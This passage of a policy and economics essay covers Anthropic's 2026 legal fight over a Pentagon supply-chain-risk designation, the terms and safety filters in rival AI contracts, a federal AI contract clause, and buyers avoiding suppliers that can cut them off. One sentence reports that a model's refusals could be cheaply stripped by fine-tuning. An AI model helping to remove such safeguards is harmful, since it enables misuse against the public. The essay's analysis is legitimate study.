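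The Department made its designation under two laws, a 2011 statute on its own supply chain and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers procurement across the government. The law firm Jones Walker explains that a company challenging an exclusion under the 2018 act must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

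In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The 2011 statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read the statute as covering covert acts, so she concluded that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms falls outside it, however stubborn the supplier is.

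She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written that its risk level rose partly because of its behaviour in the press. The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. It added that officials would hardly have kept negotiating if the company's speech had been the problem. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company in public while still expecting to make a quiet deal.

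The timing fits both accounts. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but also on the deadline Hegseth had set two days before that refusal. The wording of the announcements and the memo, and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, are better evidence for Lin's view. The ban covered work that had nothing to do with the military, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

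Anthropic's inability to access its deployed models helped it in this court. Lin held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before the designation, because the risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected. If Anthropic had kept a way to switch the models off, what Michael originally feared would at least have been technically possible, and the company would have had to argue about its intentions instead.

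The Department had also made procedural mistakes. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures the Department had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also stressed that the Department was still free to choose another AI supplier.

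Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for a military to reject the restrictions, since it may not know until a crisis what it will need. It is a weaker reason for the designation, because the Department could have avoided the uncertainty by buying from someone else.

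### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less receptive from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It described the harm to Anthropic as relatively contained and was reluctant to manage the Department's supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

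On September 25, D.C. Circuit judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Department had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny quotes the main passages of his opinion.

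Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The Department could keep a version it had tested and trusted, but it would fall behind. The majority treated Anthropic's control over the next version as continuing power over the customer.

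This answers Lin's point that the Department decides when to install a new model, because control over timing matters less if the customer eventually has to update. But the two judges were also applying different laws. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but he did not think that statute governed the case before him.

The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that any failure to give earlier notice had done no harm, because the Department sent its evidence on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused on June 3 to change its decision. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. On free speech, the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

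A simple calculation shows both the logic of the majority's view and a gap in it. Suppose that interference during an operation would be 50 times as bad for the Department as changing supplier. If changing supplier removed the risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of interference was above 2%. Now suppose officials see a 2% chance that the developer will shut off the model and a separate 3% chance that it will tamper with a new version. Proof that the developer cannot shut off the model would lower the total from about 5% to 3%, but changing supplier would still be worthwhile.

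But a new supplier would also train new versions. If officials put the chance of tampering at 3% for Anthropic and 2% for a rival, changing supplier would reduce the expected loss by 10 but cost 20. The Department's case therefore depends on how much less it can trust Anthropic than other suppliers, which it cannot judge from the lack of a switch.

Accepting the Department's terms might not have settled the dispute either. Government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by agreeing on February 27. Her conclusion may go too far, because Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic agreed, and the lawyers made their argument months later. But if she is right, the threat gave Anthropic no reason to comply, because complying would not have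 prevented the punishment.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that the word covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

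Her reading would give developers a reason to be open. A company that stated its restrictions in the contract could lose the sale, but the government could not treat it as a saboteur. Under the majority's reading, being honest about what it built into the model gives a company no legal protection, so it has less to lose by keeping quiet. This seems bad for the Department, which has more to fear from hidden behaviour than from a restriction it can read.

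The majority's best answer is that a soldier whose software refuses to work is in the same danger whatever the developer's motives. That is true of a refusal trained into the model, but less convincing for the two restrictions, which were contract terms and could not make Claude refuse anything.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and conflicts with Lin's judgment and earlier precedents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association had supported Anthropic in court, and its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts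 as a supply chain risk.

The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, although Lin has set aside the one under the 2011 law.

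### Which conditions for a useful commitment did Anthropic meet?

Anthropic really was unable to control the copies already in use, and this was hard to reverse. Most negotiators can't offer that much, and the government eventually stopped arguing about shut-off. But this inability met few of the other conditions that Schelling's theory requires.

Most importantly, the lack of a switch to stop forbidden uses did not prevent Anthropic from conceding what the Department wanted. The Department asked for a contract term and for new models on that term, and Anthropic could supply both, because a developer can permit a use even if it cannot stop it. Unlike the developer in the compliance game, Anthropic had nothing to rebuild, so lacking a switch did not make it harder to comply.

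The Department also did not acknowledge in time that Anthropic could not shut off its deployed systems. Hegseth announced the designation on February 27 and called his decision final. The government dropped its claim about shut-off only during the litigation, when a retreat would have embarrassed him. Anthropic had little chance to disprove the claim earlier, because the Department disclosed the basis for its assessment only after the company sued.

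Earlier proof might not have helped. The Department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and tested every model, so some of its staff must have known how the installation worked. Michael may not have asked them, in which case earlier proof would have corrected an honest mistake. But he may have written the memo to support a decision that Hegseth had already announced, and then proof would have made no difference.

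Both sides had also made it harder for themselves to back down, Hegseth with his January order and Amodei by announcing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the term. This looks like the deadlock that Crawford and Dutta modelled, but Michael's email of March 4 suggests that neither commitment was as firm as it sounded in public.

Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. If she is right, the case also fits the regime in which the state punishes a developer to influence others, and being unable to comply gives no protection. Anthropic might then have suffered less if it had refused quietly. If the D.C. Circuit is right instead, the Department was removing a supplier that had refused an essential term, and the restrictions alone were enough to get Anthropic excluded.

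The law did more than engineering to limit the damage. Lin's order of March 26 stopped most of the measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, before Anthropic had lost most of the revenue it feared losing. Apple's victory over the Justice Department in New York had also depended on limits to the government's authority. A developer selling to a state with less independent courts could not count on this protection.

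No other developer with a working switch refused the same terms from the same officials, so there is no case to compare with Anthropic's. A switch might have made the Department more careful, or it might have confirmed Michael's fears and strengthened the government's case in court. Party politics also affected the dispute. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked the company partly because it had not supported the president. Officials might have treated another company with the same models and restrictions more gently.

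The Department's alternatives probably mattered more than the switch. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. But the government returned to Anthropic when the company had something that rivals apparently did not. Anthropic announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work on April 7. Ten days later, Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The government was then still defending the designations in both courts.

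## What terms did other AI developers get from the same customer?

The Department of War excluded Anthropic on February 27, 2026, and reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day. Once its models were deployed, Anthropic could not see or stop anything the Department did with them. OpenAI was going to run its models in a cloud, with its own filters and staff involved. If the Department had mainly feared that a supplier would interfere in an operation, it would have had more reason to exclude OpenAI than Anthropic.

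None of these contracts appears to be public in full. OpenAI published excerpts from its contract, with its own commentary. Google's terms are known from a leak to The Information, a technology news site, which other outlets then reported. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, little is public beyond what a defence official told reporters.

### OpenAI's contract and its filters

OpenAI's contract lets the Department use its system for "all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless lists three uses it rules out. Two of them, mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, are the ones Anthropic wanted to ban. The third is high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

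OpenAI compared its agreement with earlier ones, including Anthropic's, and wrote, "We think our red lines are more enforceable here." OpenAI's models run only in the cloud and never on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. The company runs the safety stack and updates the classifiers, and expects this to let it check independently whether the Department respects the limits. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers are also involved, and the company could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

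Monitoring makes breaches easier to detect, but a use is a breach only if the contract forbids it. The published wording forbids less than OpenAI's summary suggests. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the published excerpts, however, only the Department's directive on autonomous weapons carries a date, and the phrase "Department policy" does not.

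OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only system could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. The argument holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected and takes its targets from a model in a data centre.

The first version of the surveillance limit barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. After a backlash, the two sides agreed to strengthen it, but they had not formally signed the new language when Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) appeared on March 3. The addition bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system to watch Americans within the United States, including through personal data it buys from companies. The Department also affirmed that its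 intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for the Department to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

The excerpts don't settle what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. The Department has a right to all lawful uses, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack. OpenAI would have the advantage in such a dispute because it runs the filters, and the request would stay blocked until the two sides agreed or a court intervened. OpenAI therefore seems able to refuse much of what it agreed to allow.

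### Google, xAI and the later suppliers

Google appears to have given up this advantage in its agreement with the Pentagon that spring. According to the leaked account that The Jerusalem Post summarised, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters at the government's request. A source confirmed the lawful-use term to Axios. Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* called the contract more permissive than OpenAI's.

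According to Tom's Hardware, the contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

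Axios reported that critics thought both companies' commitments rested on language that was not legally binding. The criticism seems stronger against Google, because its "should not" may express only a shared hope, while OpenAI's excerpts use "will not" and "shall not", although conditions weaken them. Google kept the freedom to decline particular work, and Tom's Hardware reported that it left a $100 million Pentagon programme on drone swarms around the time it signed. But that freedom doesn't help it control what the Department does with a model it has already supplied.

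xAI had signed first. By February 23 it had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Whether xAI can monitor or block anything there is not public.

| | Anthropic (excluded) | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Most uses, with two bans | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose | All lawful use |
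| Limits on surveillance and weapons | Flat bans | Bans tied largely to law and policy | "Should not" wording | Not public |
| Safety stack | A scoring tool that could not block prompts | OpenAI runs and updates it | Google helps adjust it on request | Not public |
| Monitoring by the developer | None | Classifiers and cleared staff | Not public | Not public |
| Main evidence | Court findings | Company's excerpts and commentary | Leak | Defence official |

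On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the common purpose as "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still finalising the details. The announcement therefore shows what the Department wanted from all eight companies, but not how much control each company kept over its systems.

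The list also changed the Department's alternatives. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He described working with open-source suppliers as a new effort. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, makes open-source models, which a supplier can't withdraw once the Department has its own copy.

### A standard clause for federal buyers

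One week after the break with Anthropic, another government agency sought similar rights from every AI supplier at once. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause on March 6. It planned to add the clause to all existing and new contracts on its main schedule of suppliers, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

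GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted, and would have overridden any conflicting policy or commercial term of the supplier. This was an attempt to take residual control by contract, because an agency could have put the system to any lawful use, including one that nobody had discussed.

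GSA's draft treated the different kinds of developer control differently:

- A system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But the supplier did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read the rule as affecting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model runs, so a refusal trained into the weights could apparently stay.
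- The supplier's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government would be able to see a log of each access.
- Before replacing a model, the supplier had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version, or 15 days with a minor one.
- The supplier kept its base model, but the government would own any version customised for it under the contract.

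An irrevocable licence is only a promise, so a developer that ran the model on its own servers would still be able to turn it off. Because the licence ended with the contract, the developer could also bargain over renewal and later models.

Companies objected, and GSA narrowed the clause in June. The licence remained irrevocable but now covered only the work defined in the contract and the commercially available features needed for it, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A ban on refusals is no longer among the rights Venable lists under the new licence. The revised text also confirmed that suppliers need not disclose model weights or trade secrets, and it protected them from decommissioning costs unless they failed to fix a problem after written notice, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract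 Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The change to the licence matters most for bargaining because it moved the residual right back to the supplier. Suppose an agency buys a model to summarise benefit claims and later wants to use it to look for suspects. The March draft allowed this if it was lawful, but the June draft requires a new agreement for any use outside the defined work, so the supplier can refuse or charge for it.

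GSA issued the final version of the clause at the end of September as a deviation from its own regulations, which lets it apply the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that it still overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may now suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Suppliers must also report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's guardrails.

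The final clause also makes monitoring harder to profit from. It defines a category of information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works, even if no single record does so. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test for deciding which data needs protection.

Suppliers must make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks officials could still use these terms to force concessions from a supplier, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

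GSA retreated, while the Department got lawful-use terms from one developer after another, perhaps partly because they negotiated differently. A developer that refused the Department risked losing the work to a rival that accepted, much as carmakers did in China. GSA asked the whole industry to comment on the same text, so companies could object without giving up a sale. But the government also had less need for unrestricted use of the ordinary office software that GSA was buying.

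### Why did OpenAI get a deal when Anthropic didn't?

Technical control alone did not decide who got a contract. The developer with the most control, as far as is known, signed one, while the developer that could neither watch nor stop its models did not get one. These few companies differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that control had no effect.

Technical control may have affected the negotiations, though neither side emphasised it. OpenAI could accept "all lawful purposes" and still rely on its filters and staff. Anthropic had only its contract terms, so giving up the two bans would have left it with almost no protection against those uses. A developer without technical control may therefore fight harder over wording, which a customer like the Department particularly dislikes. Google doesn't fit this pattern, since it reportedly gave way on both its filters and its wording.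 A developer's willingness to insist therefore also matters.

The clearest difference between the companies is in their contract wording. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted a lawful-use standard, while Anthropic insisted on bans that went beyond existing law. But the gap was narrower than the slogans suggest. The Department had offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own proposed language on surveillance and autonomy, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. By March 2, OpenAI had announced an explicit limit on surveillance with purchased data. The Department was apparently willing to put some limits in writing for a company that accepted the lawful-use standard. OpenAI says it asked the Department to offer every developer the same terms and doesn't know why Anthropic could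 not reach such a deal.

The order of signing probably affected the terms too. Until February, Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems. Grok was then an alternative, but according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, officials considered it less advanced and less reliable and admitted that it would be hard to replace Claude with it. So OpenAI was negotiating with a customer that was about to lose its best supplier. By the time Google signed, the Department also had a deal with OpenAI.

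Suppose an agreement with one more developer creates 100 in value, and the developer gets nothing if talks fail. If the Department's alternatives are worth 20, an equal split of the gains gives the developer 40. If they are worth 60, the developer gets only 20. This would explain why OpenAI kept control of its filters and Google reportedly did not. But Google may have cared less about keeping control, and the explanation does not fit xAI, which accepted the Department's standard when alternatives to Claude were scarcest.

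Anthropic's public conflict with the Department explains its punishment better than it explains the failed deal. OpenAI publicly opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and kept its own agreement, so the Department tolerated open disagreement from a company that had already accepted its main term. Anthropic disagreed publicly while the term was still in dispute, which made it more embarrassing for either side to concede. Other contractors may have concluded that they should keep quiet. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's decision could make them more careful about publicising disputes with the Department.

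The effect of politics is the hardest to isolate, because there is no clear case of a company that the administration disliked but that accepted its terms. GSA's dealings with Anthropic offer a partial test. On October 27, a month after the appeals court upheld the designation, GSA expanded its agreement to sell Claude to federal agencies, with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Political hostility evidently did not stop all federal purchases, although by then the California court had blocked most of the wider measures against Anthropic.

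## Do customers avoid suppliers who can switch them off?

The Department of War signed with OpenAI even though OpenAI kept filters that could block the Department's requests. Other buyers have left suppliers that could cut them off. Most of these buyers were governments or public bodies with a particular reason to expect trouble, and some moved to another supplier that could also cut them off.

### Weaponized interdependence

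The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can use a commercial service as a weapon. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new members gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. For an AI service, the equivalent powers are monitoring its use and shutting it off.

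One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

Governments pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, and SWIFT's own goodwill did not protect them. Similarly, a foreign customer may trust an American AI developer completely and still fear that the American government will make the developer cut off service. A promise from the developer does little to ease that fear, because the government can order the developer to break it.

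Farrell and Newman expected states that felt exposed to look for ways around the hubs, but these have proved hard to build. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company, INSTEX, so that European firms could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed a single transaction and closed in 2023. A payment channel is of little use until banks and traders join it, whereas an AI model works just as well if nobody else uses it. A customer can therefore leave an AI developer without persuading anyone else to switch, although it has to redo its own integration.

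### Nvidia's chips in China

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. The regulator was concerned about "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. That May, members of the US Congress had proposed a law requiring location checks on exported chips. No such requirement was in force, but the proposal gave China a reason to ask whether the chips could be tracked.

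Nvidia replied in English and Chinese that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers could exploit a built-in switch and that customers would lose trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government. Researchers found basic flaws in that chip. The paper also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

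Sales did not recover after the denial. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, the month the US government blocked further exports. The government relented in July, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter that ended in October.

Chinese companies bought American chips when both governments let them, so fear of a switch doesn't explain this collapse well. The United States relaxed its rules for the more powerful H200 in January 2026 and then approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Meanwhile, Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. It had withheld approval for large-scale imports, so about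 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

Other buyers took legal risks to get the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Many companies in China therefore did not avoid the supplier, even though their government did.

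Even if Nvidia's chips had no kill switch, as the company said, Beijing had good reason to worry because the United States could still block future shipments. Like the F-35's buyers, China depended on what its supplier would provide after the first delivery. Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry, which gives it a motive unrelated to security for restricting imports.

### Checking where a chip is

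The American proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns monitoring. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that shows whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The mechanism could be as simple as a periodic inspection. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at short notice, because otherwise a company can move incriminating items before the inspector arrives.

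The toughest option is for the chip to send a signal when it comes online. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delay.

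The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing from them.

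By then Nvidia already had much of the technology. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets them prove to American export officials which chips they have and where the chips are. It covered more than 100,000 chips at the time.

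In 2025 Nvidia defended software that the user controls, contrasting it with hardware switches. It has kept its word on hardware, but the software is now mandatory for neoclouds. A company that controls the supply of the next product could make monitoring a condition of sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

It is not yet clear whether the neoclouds will leave. According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia had also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and one reaction was that this would "definitely hurt business". When buyers have no equally good chip to switch to, complaints like this are weak evidence that they will leave.

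The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. On December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of those two would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. According to Faisal, the other would require ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. All three bills rely on monitoring or on withholding new products and maintenance, and none provides for switching off a chip.

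### The prosecutor's email and the army's recordings

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. That statement leaves open who disconnected Khan's account and on whose instructions.

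Most of the court's staff were never cut off, but in October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. The court has only about 1,800 workstations, according to press reports, so Microsoft lost little money. The switch is still the clearest case of a buyer leaving because of a cut-off, since the court had already seen what American sanctions might do and could expect more.

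In the second case, Microsoft acted on its own policy. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

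Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data, because it respects customers' privacy. It found support for the newspaper's account in its own business records, including how much storage in the Netherlands the Israeli defence ministry was using. A supplier that bills by use can therefore monitor customers to some extent even when it cannot or will not read their files, though Microsoft needed journalists to tell it what to look for.

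The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 took its data off the Dutch servers within days of the first article and planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon is also an American company and can cut customers off too. The unit seems to have wanted a supplier that was less likely to do so, which was cheaper than building a system that no supplier could switch off. The Israeli defence ministry also remained a Microsoft customer for other work, including cybersecurity.

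### European governments and local suppliers

The court's experience became a standard argument for buying from European suppliers, but some buyers had already begun to switch. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to move about 30,000 employees off Microsoft's software, both to gain more control over its data and to save money. In December 2025 its government estimated that it would save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million. A buyer expecting savings of that size might have switched even without fearing a cut-off.

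The European Commission's purchasing is more directly about control. In October 2025 it invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years and scored bidders partly on how well they could protect the service from the effects of foreign laws and supply chains. Gartner, a research firm, forecast in early 2026 that European spending on "sovereign" cloud infrastructure, which keeps data and control within one jurisdiction, would rise from about $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026.

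That growth starts from a low base. According to Synergy Research Group, another research firm, European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and was still about 15% in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70%. European providers roughly tripled their revenue over the whole period, but the market grew faster.

Some sovereign spending also goes to American companies. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own local management. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court against any order to suspend its services in Europe, though it could lose. These offers might persuade a cautious buyer to stay, but neither company has given up the technical power to stop a service. On monitoring, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would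 never reach American authorities without France's agreement.

Europe's purchases only partly support Farrell and Newman's prediction. Public bodies are spending substantial sums to reduce their exposure, but they have started with email and office software, which are relatively easy to replace, and few have moved their most demanding systems.

### Why developers publish weights, and what it costs them

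A developer can remove a customer's fear of a cut-off by publishing its model's weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for this in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), writing that organisations don't want to depend on a model they cannot run themselves, because its supplier could change the model, alter the terms or stop serving them. Once they have the weights, they can also train the model on private data without sending that data to anyone.

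Zuckerberg was just as frank about how releasing the Llama models served Meta's interests. Giving a model away would undercut the main business of a company that sold access, but Meta earned its money from advertising. Meta could also use the tools outsiders built for Llama, if many of them did so. And he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way it had depended on Apple's rules for iPhone apps.

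A developer first gives up its power to set the price. Suppose a model costs 4 to run for a certain amount of work, and its developer would charge 15 if no one else could offer it. If the developer publishes the weights, any cloud company can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards 4. The developer may still earn something as one host among many, but it can no longer collect the extra 11.

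A developer that gives up control of a deployed model also gives up the ability to recall it. American investigators and an AI developer judged in 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut the share of harmful requests it refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Zhipu can publish a safer successor, but it cannot recall this model.

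Enforcing the licence is hard as well. Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not cut off the researchers' access and had little prospect of suing the Chinese army. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama, and it did not have to deliver anything to them.

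Meta has since become less open. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Safety may have been the main reason, but Meta is also spending heavily on AI, which gives it a growing interest in charging for it. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness had depended on Meta not needing to charge for access to its models.

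### American companies and Chinese models

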